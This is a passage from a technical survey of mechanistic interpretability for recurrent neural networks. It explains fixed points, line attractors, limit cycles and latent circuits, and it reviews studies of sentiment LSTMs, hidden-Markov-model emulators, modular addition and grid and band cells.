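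AlexNet's magenta-dot channel would be a good place to look for a second circuit, because its known circuit has only 13 kernels. One could exclude those kernels from the search and see whether it finds another small circuit with the same responses. If it did, moving the dot and changing its colour would show whether the two circuits compute the same thing.

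## Recurrent computation as movement of the hidden state

Because a recurrent network applies the same weights to a changing state, many researchers try to explain how the whole hidden state moves rather than what each unit does. They treat the state as a point in a space with one axis per unit. As the network reads a review word by word, the point traces a path through that space. For an LSTM, the point's coordinates have to include the cell state as well as the hidden state.

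### Fixed points and slow points

Let $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ stand for the update of any recurrent network. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant:

$$F(h^*, x) = h^*$$

A fixed point is an attractor if nearby states move towards it. It is a saddle if states move towards it along some directions and away from it along others. At a slow point, the state moves so little per step that the movement hardly matters over the length of the task. A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. States beside the line move back to it and states on the line stay where they are, so the network can store a number as a position along the line.

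A single unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. Starting from 0.1, the unit goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 on its way to 0.96, and starting from −0.1 it goes to −0.96. The outer two points are attractors and 0 separates them, so the unit can store one bit.

Running a network until it settles will find attractors but not saddles. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for both by minimising the squared speed of the state:

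$$q(h) = \tfrac12 \,\| F(h, x) - h \|^2$$

(Their own networks run in continuous time, so the rate of change takes the place of $F(h,x) - h$.) The search starts from states the network visits in normal use and adjusts $h$ while keeping the weights fixed. At a fixed point, $q$ is exactly zero, and a minimum slightly above zero marks a slow point.

Sussillo and Barak tried their search for fixed points on a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. A pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three inputs sets the matching output, which the network must hold until the next pulse on that input. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To see whether the network uses the saddles to switch between memories,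 they gradually increased the size of one input pulse. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to a saddle, until the pulse was large enough to move the state to the other attractor.

### How long a state keeps information

Near a fixed point, a linear equation approximates the update. If $\Delta h$ is the distance from the fixed point, and the input is measured from the constant input there, usually zero, then

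$$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + B\,x_t$$

The Jacobian $J$ holds the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old state, and $B$ holds the derivatives of the new state with respect to the input. The approximation always works in some region around a fixed point, though it may be tiny. Around a slow point, the approximation may work only at middle distances, because the leftover drift outweighs the linear term when the state is too close to the point, and the curvature of $F$ outweighs it when the state is too far away.

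Along certain directions, the eigenvectors of $J$, the update simply multiplies the state by a number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. After $k$ steps a contribution has shrunk to $\lambda^k$ of its size. Writing this as $e^{-k/\tau}$ gives a memory time of

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}$$

steps for $|\lambda| < 1$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the memory time is about 100 steps, after which 37 per cent of the contribution remains. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it is about 1.4 steps, and only 0.1 per cent remains after ten. A contribution with $\lambda = 1$ never fades.

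A long memory time is useful only for inputs that reach the slow direction. Consider a network of two units with

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every state $(a, 0)$ is a fixed point, so these states form a line attractor. If an input puts the state at (0, 1), the state moves to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and approaches (1, 0). The network therefore stores the input in the first unit, although the input affected only the second. If the input puts the state at (1, −1), the state shrinks to zero and the network stores nothing. The amount stored is the sum of the two coordinates. In general it is $\ell \cdot Bx$, where $\ell$ is the left eigenvector of $J$, here (1, 1). The right eigenvector, here (1, 0), gives the direction in which the network stores it.

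### A line attractor for sentiment

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied these tools to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The researchers used four architectures: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a GRU and a simpler gated network, the update gate RNN. They trained each on three datasets: Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

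The activity of the LSTM's individual units on Yelp reviews looked hard to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in its hidden state over 1,000 reviews. With the input held at zero, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. The curve ran in roughly the same direction as the output weights, so moving the state along it changes the predicted sentiment.

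The slowest direction at these fixed points had a memory time of around 1,000 words, and the next two had memory times of around 100. Yelp reviews in this dataset average about 175 words. By the formula above, the slowest direction would keep 84 per cent of the first word's contribution until the end of a review of that length, and the next two about 17 per cent.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then computed $\ell \cdot Bx$ for individual words. Positive and negative words moved the state in opposite directions along the line, and neutral words barely moved it. The LSTM therefore keeps a running total of positive and negative words. Nearly all other combinations of architecture and dataset gave the same result, although the plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

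The linear approximation is good for one step but poor for a whole review. Using the nearest fixed point, it predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10 per cent of the state's length. If a word moves the state by a fifth of that length, the error is half the distance moved. Errors accumulated over many words, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. The line attractor therefore describes how this LSTM behaves locally, but one set of linear equations cannot replace it. The task itself needs little nonlinearity, since a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM.

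A linear system also adds up the effects of its inputs, so it cannot capture interactions between words. The test accuracies (in per cent) indicate how much a linear description leaves out.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Plain recurrent network | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
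| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

The bag-of-words model beat all four recurrent networks on the IMDB reviews, so unsurprisingly these networks mostly count words. On Yelp, the gated networks did about two points better than the bag-of-words model, and a running total cannot explain the difference.

### How "not" changes the next word

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for the mechanism behind this processing in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words in each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 per cent, which confirms that it uses word order.

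They began with an artificial language in which "good" is worth 1, "extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. A GRU trained to track the total again had a line attractor. "Good" and "bad" moved the state along the line, but "extremely" and "not" pushed it off the line, where later words affected it differently. The state stayed off the line for as long as each modifier applied, which was one step after "extremely" and four after "not".

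For the GRU trained on Yelp, they measured how a modifier changes the effect of a later word $x$ on the output:

$$w \cdot (B_{\text{mod}} - B_*)\,x$$

Here $w$ denotes the output weights, $B_*$ is the sensitivity to inputs on the line, and $B_{\text{mod}}$ is the sensitivity just after the modifier. The expression approximates the interaction between the two words, relative to a baseline with neither word. In the artificial language, "good" adds 1 on its own and −1 after "not", so the interaction is −2. Contextual decomposition can score such an interaction in a particular sentence, but the change in sensitivity also explains how it arises.

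Among the 10,000 most common words, those that changed the sensitivity most included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". Some were less obvious, such as "zero", which matters before "stars". Two directions accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variance in where these words pushed the state. In the plane formed by these directions, negations lay on one side and intensifiers on the other. The average memory times in the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 words, so five words after a modifier, about 15 per cent of its effect remains in the faster-decaying direction and 31 per cent in the slower one.

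The best evidence comes from an intervention in which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed, at every step, the part of the state that lay in the three main modifier directions. Accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words, whereas removing three random directions made almost no difference. In example reviews, "not" and "extremely" lost their effect while the GRU still added up the other words normally.

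They also added the mechanism to a bag-of-words model by letting modifiers affect later words, with an effect that decays with distance, and by giving extra weight to words near the beginning and end of a review. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, compared with 95.84 for the GRU. The weights for these additions were trained on reviews, not taken from the GRU, so the result shows that a mechanism of this kind is enough to explain most of the GRU's advantage. The plain recurrent network had no clear modifier directions, and shuffling the words did not lower its accuracy.

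### Variables that move through the state

A line attractor stores one number by keeping the state still, but some tasks require a network to store a whole sequence and use its items in turn. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann, 2023) proposes that plain recurrent networks do this with a row of subspaces, which it calls variable memories. At every step, the network copies the contents of each subspace into the one before it and computes new contents for the last subspace, which the output weights also read.

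Suppose a network has to repeat three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, over and over. After the input ends, the three subspaces hold $(a, b, c)$. In this task the new contents of the last subspace are just the old contents of the first, so the state goes through

$$(a,b,c) \to (b,c,a) \to (c,a,b) \to (a,b,c)$$

The last entry gives the outputs $a$, $b$, $c$ in order. The stored numbers move between entries without changing value, so looking for a constant hidden state would miss how the memory works. The eigenvalues of this update all have magnitude 1, so the stored numbers don't decay, and they lie 120 degrees apart in the complex plane, which corresponds to a cycle of three steps.

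Karuvally and colleagues trained networks on four tasks of this kind and compared the angles of their eigenvalues with the predicted angles. In most of the networks that did the task well, the average error was at most about 0.01. Any linear network that repeats arbitrary sequences must have these eigenvalues, so a match mainly shows that the trained network works almost linearly.

Karuvally and colleagues checked this more directly using the weights. They worked backwards from the output weights to find the subspaces, then rewrote the recurrent weight matrix with those subspaces as axes. In 128-unit networks that had learned to repeat eight vectors of eight numbers, the rewritten matrix clearly showed that each variable is copied to the one before it. The hidden state had looked meaningless unit by unit, but along the new axes it showed the stored items moving from variable to variable.

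The method is sensitive to small errors in the estimated subspaces, and it fails when the network has too few dimensions. One network had to store 80 binary values but had only 63 directions that did not fade. It apparently used a nonlinear code, and rewriting its state in terms of the subspaces did not make the state readable. Csordás and colleagues found a similar limit in GRUs, where edits to position subspaces worked in large networks but not in small ones.

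### Motifs shared between tasks

A network that learns several tasks might build separate dynamics for each or reuse the same ones. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) trained single networks on 15 tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. In one, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, holds it through a delay and then responds in that direction. In another, MemoryAnti, it must respond in the opposite direction. A separate rule input indicates the current task.

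During the delay, the networks stored the direction on a ring attractor, a closed circle of fixed points. At the signal to respond, the ring turned so that the output weights could read the position on it. To find out whether this was still the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues mixed the two inputs,

$$(1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{delay}} + \alpha\,x_{\text{respond}}$$

and searched for fixed points at each value of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The ring was there every time and moved smoothly. Mixing the rule inputs of MemoryPro and MemoryAnti gave a similar result. The stimulus sent the state to a different fixed point in each task, but from then on both tasks used the same ring. Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable structures dynamical motifs.

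For other pairs of tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped partway through the mixture of the two inputs, which suggests that these tasks did not share motifs. The jump does not prove that the motifs are separate, since another path between the inputs might avoid it. Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so limited size was not the only reason for sharing.

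Motifs also predicted which earlier tasks would help a network learn a new one. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on other tasks, froze all their weights, and trained only the weights from a new rule input for MemoryAnti. Networks trained on the other 14 tasks learned it quickly. So did networks trained on only two tasks, one requiring an opposite response without a memory delay and one requiring memory without an opposite response. If neither of the two earlier tasks involved an opposite response, learning was slow and unreliable.

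### Loops in recurrent policies

A recurrent policy is a recurrent network that chooses actions. In February 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues reported in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* that the states of such networks settle into loops, not fixed points. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba models on mazes and simple video games. Each agent attempted the same maze or level several times, returning to the start after each attempt but keeping its hidden state.

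After a few attempts the agent repeated one route, and its hidden state followed a closed loop. When Li and colleagues disturbed the state, it usually returned to the loop, which makes the loop a limit cycle. In the games Bossfight and Bigfish, the state took much longer to return. Li and colleagues suggest that the moving enemies and fish disrupt the regular pattern of observations.

A loop like this can arise without much learning. Suppose the observations repeat every $T$ steps, and each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $r$. A full round then multiplies it by at most $r^T$. With $r = 0.95$ and $T = 50$, each round shrinks the distance to about 8 per cent or less, so all states converge on one loop. To find loops that matter for behaviour, Li and colleagues replayed a recorded sequence of observations from 100,000 random starting states. They kept only the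 loops that would produce the actions that had led to those observations, which ruled out most of them.

They then compared the positions of the loops in state space with the shapes of the agents' routes. For each setting, they looked for pairs of directions, one in state space and one in the space of route shapes, along which loop position and route shape were most strongly correlated. In trained networks, the first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7. In an untrained network whose states were adjusted to give the right actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the third pair.

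To test whether GRU agents in mazes use these directions, Li and colleagues changed the agents' initial hidden state. The table gives the most common time the agents took to settle on the best route.

| Initial hidden state | Steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Zero, as usual | about 250 |
| Copied from the agent's final loop | about 50 |
| Copied, with only the route-related directions kept and the rest random | about 50 |
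| Copied, with the route-related directions random and the rest kept | about 250 |

Keeping only the route-related directions preserved the whole advantage, and randomising them removed it. This is good evidence that they carry the agent's knowledge of the route. The agent may still need the rest of the state. Li and colleagues changed the state only once, at the start, so the network could have restored the other directions within a few steps. They ran this test in only one of their settings, so it is not yet causal evidence about Mamba or the video games.

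### Changing inputs and missing weights

Linear approximations can partly predict the hidden state's movement even far from any fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. The state circled a fixed point at a considerable distance, but the rotation speed calculated at the fixed point closely matched the wave's frequency. Nothing guarantees such agreement, so researchers have to check it in each case.

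Fixed points are harder to use when the input changes, because each one is defined for a constant input. In the 15-task networks, the inputs stay constant within each period of a task, apart from noise, and *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) gives this as the reason fixed points can explain those networks. A network that reads text receives a different input at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could still find useful fixed points with a zero input, because the average word vector in their networks was very close to zero and the state happened to stay near those points. Driscoll and colleagues warn that fixed points may not capture tasks such as tracking a continuously changing input.

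A description of the flow also leaves open which weights produce it. The two-unit network above has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5, and so does

$$J' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both networks have a line attractor and the same memory times, but in one network the second unit feeds into the first, while in the other the units are not connected. In a plain recurrent network, one can recover the connections from the full Jacobian, because each entry is a recurrent weight multiplied by the slope of the nonlinearity. In an LSTM, the Jacobian mixes the weights of three gates and the candidate, so tracing the flow back to particular weights is harder.

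To link motifs to groups of units, Driscoll and colleagues grouped units by the task periods in which their activity varied most, then set one group at a time to zero. Ablating a group that was active in delayed responses stopped the ring from turning towards the output and impaired only tasks with a delayed response. But the boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary, and some ablations had to combine two groups. The approach also depends on the nonlinearity. In networks whose units could only be positive, motifs lined up with groups of units, but in tanh networks they lay along other directions, so ablating whole units would not isolate them.

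## Which neurons and connections drive a recurrent network's dynamics

A line attractor or a loop describes how the hidden state moves, but different connections can produce the same movement, so explaining it mechanistically requires finding the units and weights that cause it. Much of this work comes from neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks on tasks they also give to animals and look for mechanisms that a brain might share.

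### A small circuit inside a large network

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, trained plain recurrent networks of 50 units to make context-dependent decisions. A cue indicates whether the network should judge the colour or the motion of the stimulus that follows. In the colour context, the correct answer is "right" for red and "left" for green. In the motion context, it is the direction of motion. A red stimulus moving left therefore requires different answers in the two contexts.

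Most units respond to a mixture of context, colour, motion and choice, so the weights between them look meaningless. Langdon and Engel assume that a much smaller circuit generates this activity:

$$y = Qx \qquad\quad \dot x = -x + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{rec}}\,x + w_{\text{in}}\,u) \qquad\quad z = w_{\text{out}}\,x$$

Here $y$ is the activity of the 50 units, $u$ is the input and $z$ is the output. The vector $x$ holds the activity of eight nodes, two each for context, colour, motion and choice, and $\dot x$ is its rate of change. Each column of $Q$ gives the pattern of activity across the 50 units that corresponds to one node. The columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. A fitting procedure adjusts $Q$ and the small circuit's weights until the circuit reproduces both the units' activity and the network's output.

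The fitted circuit accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the units' activity on new trials. The red node and the rightward node excite the "right" choice node, and the other two stimulus nodes excite the "left" one. The colour context node inhibits both motion nodes, and the motion context node inhibits both colour nodes. This inhibition suppresses the irrelevant property before it can affect the choice.

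A good fit doesn't guarantee that the large network works this way. But the fitting procedure never uses the large network's recurrent weights $W_{\text{rec}}$, so they provide a separate test. If the small circuit is correct, then

$$Q^{\mathsf T} W_{\text{rec}}\, Q = w_{\text{rec}}$$

Suppose that units 1 and 2 carry the motion context node with loadings of 0.6 and 0.8, that unit 3 alone carries the red node, and that the weights from units 1 and 2 to unit 3 are 0.2 and −1.4. The connection from the context node to the red node is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−1.4) = −1, so context inhibits the red node, although the weight from unit 1 alone suggests excitation. In the trained network, connections calculated this way correlated at 0.89 with those of the fitted circuit.

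By the same relation, adding $\delta\, q_i q_j^{\mathsf T}$ to the large network's $W_{\text{rec}}$, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are columns of $Q$, changes the small circuit's connection from node $j$ to node $i$ by $\delta$. In the example, halving the inhibition means adding 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the two weights, which become 0.5 and −1.0. The connection between the nodes is then 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5.

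When Langdon and Engel weakened the inhibition from the motion context node to the colour nodes, colour influenced the network's answers on motion trials, as expected from the small circuit. Weakening the connection from the red node to the "right" choice node reduced the number of "right" answers on colour trials. These tests are more specific than ablating units, because each changes only one or two of the proposed connections and checks a prediction about which trials the network will do worse on.

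They also explain why earlier studies had found little suppression. A linear decoder trained to read motion from the units' activity found it just as strongly on colour trials, when motion was irrelevant. But the decoder had found motion information that the network doesn't use. Pushing the activity along the decoder's direction barely changed the network's answers, whereas an equally strong push along the small circuit's motion direction did change them.

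Langdon and Engel repeated the analysis on 200 networks with different random starting weights. Circuits fitted repeatedly to one network were nearly identical (an average correlation of 0.98), while those from different networks fell into three clusters. Circuits in all three clusters used suppression, though in two of them the inhibition was uneven. These results are good evidence that the method finds stable circuits, at least when researchers can name the nodes in advance. Eight directions accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variance in the network's activity, so the task was well suited to a circuit of eight nodes.

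### Kick neurons

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, studied networks that have to generate random behaviour themselves, unlike in the decision task, where the input determines what the network should do. A hidden Markov model is a process that jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the visible outputs. The simplest one they used has two states and a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step, so it stays in a state for 20 steps on average. One state nearly always produces output 1, and the other nearly always produces output 3.

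The networks had 150 ReLU units, and their only input was 100 new random numbers at every step. They were trained by comparing the distribution of their output sequences with that of the hidden Markov model. Without noise, each network always settled at a single fixed point, so it did not have a separate attractor for each hidden state, with noise occasionally moving it from one to the other. With noise, its state circulated around a closed orbit that passed through two slow regions, one for each hidden state.

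Torre and colleagues divided the orbit according to how long the network would take, on average, to change its most likely output.

| Region | Steps until the output changes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | more than 8 | Small disturbances fade, and the state lingers |
| Kick zone | 2 to 8 | Disturbances grow along a few directions |
| Transition | fewer than 2 | The state moves almost predictably to the other cluster |

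To confirm the role of noise, they started 30 runs from the same state with different noise. Runs that started in a transition stayed close together, while those that started in a cluster spread out, and only some of these crossed the kick zone.

Six units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, appear to start the transitions. They form two groups of three, one for each direction of travel. Each group's total input is strongly negative in the cluster the state is leaving, close to zero in the kick zone and positive during the transition. The units within a group excite one another and inhibit the other group.

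Because of the ReLU, noise changes such a unit's average output only when its input is near the threshold. Suppose noise adds either 1 or −1 to the input with equal probability. If the input without noise is −3, the unit outputs 0 in both cases. If it is 0, the unit outputs 1 or 0, so noise raises the average output from 0 to 0.5. If it is 3, the unit outputs 4 or 2, and the average is 3, the same as without noise. A linear analysis would not show this effect, because noise that averages zero doesn't change the average output of a linear system.

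The kick neurons receive much of their noise from two larger populations, comprising about 70 units. Each population excites itself and one group of kick neurons, and inhibits the other population and the other group. Each population adds up noise over many steps until the kick neurons it excites reach their threshold, and the circuit then switches quickly.

Torre and colleagues tested this by changing parts of the circuit, then running the network for 60 steps with the same starting states and noise as in the unaltered runs.

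| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Silence the kick neurons | The state stays in its cluster |
| Remove the noise that reaches them from the larger populations | The state stays in its cluster |
| Double the kick neurons' activity or this noise | The state overshoots the other cluster |
| Alter neurons outside the larger populations | The state still switches between clusters |

The silenced network also lost the Jacobian eigenvalues associated with rotation, which is consistent with a return to a single fixed point. The doubling results are especially useful because general damage to the network would be unlikely to make the state travel too far in the right direction. The control shows that the source of the noise matters. A further control could silence other groups of three equally active units to check that switching depends specifically on these six.

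The same kind of circuit appeared in networks trained on other hidden Markov models. With three states that can each switch to any other, the network formed three orbits, one for each pair of states, with the same zones and connections. With up to five states arranged in a line, the network still formed a single orbit with two slow regions, and produced the finer gradations by changing how the output weights mapped the orbit to outputs.

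These networks may imitate the hidden Markov model less closely than the match in their outputs suggests. A two-state hidden Markov model is equally likely to switch at every step, however long it has been in its current state. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as almost periodic, which would make a switch more likely the longer the network stays in a state. Most of their measures of success, such as how often each output follows another, would not detect this difference, but the distribution of times between switches would.

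### Circuits that change from step to step

The kick neurons matter only at certain moments. Ablating a unit for a whole run does not show when it matters. For example, one unit might write a cue into memory at step 20 and another might hold it until step 100. Ablating either unit for the whole run would make the network's answer wrong, but ablating the first only after step 20 would do no harm.

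*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025) therefore ablates units only within a chosen window of time. It combines this with the Jacobian at each step of the network's actual path, which need not pass near a fixed point. For a plain ReLU network,

$$J_t = D_t W$$

where $W$ holds the recurrent weights and $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is active at step $t$ and a 0 for every other unit. This gives the effective connectivity, the influence that each unit has on each other unit at that moment. If the weight from unit A to unit B is 2 but B's total input is −1, a small change in A has no effect on B. When B's input rises to 1, the effective connection becomes 2. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps gives the influence over a longer interval.

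*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) averages the Jacobian over 11 states to estimate the fixed connections in a simulated zebrafish, whose true connections are known. Averaging avoids misleading zeros from saturated units, but it would also hide changes in the Jacobian from one moment to the next.

The 2025 study first tested its method on networks whose mechanisms were already known. One was a ring attractor, in which a bump of activity marks a position on a circle. The method recovered the circuits that hold the bump still, move it smoothly and make it jump. In another test, the network had to infer the state of a hidden Markov model, and the extracted circuits performed as well as the full network.

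The study then examined a network that stores bits and must respond differently depending on context. Each unit could only excite or only inhibit others, as most neurons do. Mutual excitation dominated the circuit that held the memory, while inhibitory units joined the circuit that changed the memory at the moments of transition. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed the same, but the effective connections in a separate gating circuit changed. A single diagram averaged over the trial would have merged the memory and gating circuits.

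*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026) applies the approach to networks with anatomical constraints, trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior data from mouse visual cortex. It focuses on VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neuron. The analysis recovered their involvement in processing unexpected stimuli and found that they contribute only at particular times. It also suggests that the cells' own timing drives the network's prediction errors, which signal a difference between expected and actual input.

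These findings about the trained network apply to the mouse only if both use the same mechanism, which experimenters could test by silencing VIP cells during the same window. The Jacobian and ablation analyses can also give different results, because a Jacobian describes the effect of a small change, while ablating an active unit is often a large change that switches other ReLU units on or off.

### Addition on a circle

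In some networks, researchers can read the computation more directly from the weights. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a plain recurrent network with 256 tanh units to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received the two numbers and an equals sign, one at a time, then output its answer. After training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered the rest correctly.

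The network represents each number as an angle, or more exactly as several angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the pair $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\sin(\omega_k a)$, where $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles:

$$\cos\omega_k(a+b) = \cos\omega_k a\,\cos\omega_k b - \sin\omega_k a\,\sin\omega_k b$$

with a similar formula for the sine. If the output weights give each possible answer $c$ the score

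$$\sum_k \cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$$

the correct answer scores highest, because every term equals 1. Angles wrap around after a full turn, so the remainder needs no separate step.

The network mainly used six of the 56 possible frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. One frequency could be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would then score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 47, an answer that is wrong by 12 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 47 × 12 is one less than a multiple of 113. The same wrong answer scores −0.65 at frequency 6, so using several frequencies separates the correct answer from the rest much more clearly.

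The weights have a matching structure. Rangamani split each weight matrix into components, each the product of one input pattern and one output pattern, and kept only the largest. The network still answered everything correctly with just 12 components in each of the matrices that read the input and produce the output, and 32 in the recurrent matrix. Twelve components are enough for a cosine and a sine at each of the six frequencies. In the output matrix, they formed six pairs, each dominated by a single frequency, so Rangamani could remove frequencies from that matrix one at a time or cumulatively.

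| Frequency removed | Accuracy without this one | Accuracy without this one and those above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.9% |

The network depends completely on the group of frequencies, but no single frequency is necessary. Someone who tested them only one at a time could conclude that none of them matters.

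The final hidden state also contains the predicted quantities. Combinations of $\cos\omega_k(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega_k(a+b)$ fit its components along the output matrix's directions with errors between 0.3 and 1.7 per cent. Further training runs gave the same structure with six to eight frequencies. Researchers had earlier found the same method of addition in a small transformer, so it isn't unique to recurrent networks.

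Rangamani's analysis doesn't explain how the network's units multiply, an important step in solving the task, although Rangamani calls the result a complete description of how the network solves it. The formula for the cosine of a sum multiplies a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. A plain recurrent network has no gate that multiplies, so the recurrent weights and tanh must produce these products. The analysis shows only that the products' result is present afterwards. This step is harder to read from the weights because components of the recurrent matrix don't match frequencies one to one.

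### Band cells and grid cells

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. Researchers have found grid cells and band cells in rodents. Grid cells fire when the animal is at the points of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor, and band cells fire when it is on one of a set of parallel stripes. Similar units appear in recurrent networks trained to compute position from velocity.

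Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, found that band cells and grid cells integrated velocity together in a trained network, whereas the usual account makes grid cells the integrators. They sorted the units by where in space they were active, then pruned the connections between the groups to see how information flows. Velocity went first to the band cells, and the grid cells supplied the position for the output.

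Based on this, they built a circuit in which each group of band cells forms a ring. A bump of activity on the ring marks the position along one direction, and movement in that direction pushes it round:

$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} + \kappa\,(e \cdot v_t) \pmod{2\pi}$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the bump's angle, $v_t$ the velocity, $e$ a vector of length 1 in the ring's preferred direction, and $\kappa$ sets the spacing of the stripes. Moving at right angles to $e$ leaves the bump where it is. A unit that receives input from three such rings, with directions 120 degrees apart, is most active where their stripes cross, and these crossings form a hexagonal lattice.

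The rings need fewer units than a two-dimensional sheet with the same resolution. If each direction needs 20 units, three rings need 60 and the sheet needs 20 × 20 = 400. *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulations with 225 to 900 units. With 225 or 400 units, circuits made only of grid cells had errors roughly ten times as large as those made only of band cells. The grid-cell circuits needed 900 units to come close to the accuracy of band-cell circuits with 225. From 400 units up, the combined circuit's errors were between those of the other two.

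If band cells integrate better alone, grid cells must have another role, which the 2026 study proposes is to represent distance. The study used a network with no velocity input, trained so that the difference between the activity patterns for two nearby positions matched the distance between them. Training on straight-line distance produced more grid-like units, while training on city-block distance, which is measured along two perpendicular axes, produced more band-like ones.

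However, the advantage of grid cells over band cells looks modest in idealised populations. Grid cells represented straight-line distance with a normalised error of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for two perpendicular sets of band cells. The comparison does not show whether three sets of band cells would do as well as grid cells.

Evidence from animals gives some support to the older model. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of grid cell theory, describes cells that respond to both a grid of positions and a direction of travel. The older model uses such cells to shift activity across the grid, and estimates of the connections between them match the pattern it requires. Disrupting grid cells while leaving other spatial cells intact impairs path integration in mice, but this would happen in either model if grid cells supply the final position.

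Dorrell and Whittington also note that networks can learn path integration without developing grid cells, and that the networks' way of updating position seems to differ from the brain's. The pathway from band to grid cells is therefore a reasonable explanation of the network Chu and colleagues dissected, but more speculative as an explanation of the brain. The toolkit *CANNs* (2026) includes a working version of the circuit Chu and colleagues constructed, extended to cells that fire at a single place. This adds little independent support, because one of the original researchers helped write the toolkit and the circuit has the proposed structure built in.

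### Beyond small networks and designed tasks

Langdon and Engel, Torre and colleagues, and Rangamani explained networks with between 50 and 256 units. The researchers chose the few variables in the tasks, so they knew what to look for. Their success doesn't show that the same methods would work on a network with thousands of units and no obvious list of variables.

As a harder test, Langdon and Engel fitted their eight-node circuit to recordings of 727 neurons in one monkey and 574 in another, made while the monkeys performed the colour and motion task. The circuit again suppressed the irrelevant property. On trials where colour and motion called for different answers, suppression was weaker when the monkey made a mistake, as the mechanism predicts. But the circuit's directions accounted for only 11 and 7 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity. The circuit may explain how the monkeys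 do this task but little of what else those neurons were doing. Langdon and Engel also couldn't alter the connections in the monkeys' brains, so they couldn't run the strongest test they had used on artificial networks.

Torre and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden Markov models are simple and symmetric, but report that preliminary analyses of natural animal behaviour point to the same mechanism. Chu and colleagues (2026) applied the grid cell idea to transformers that classify images. They replaced the two perpendicular axes that encode position with three directions 120 degrees apart, rotated by a different amount in each part of the layer. This made the encoding more than eight times as even across directions, and recognition improved on five datasets. The idea is therefore useful in larger networks, but the experiment does not show that these networks learn it on their own.

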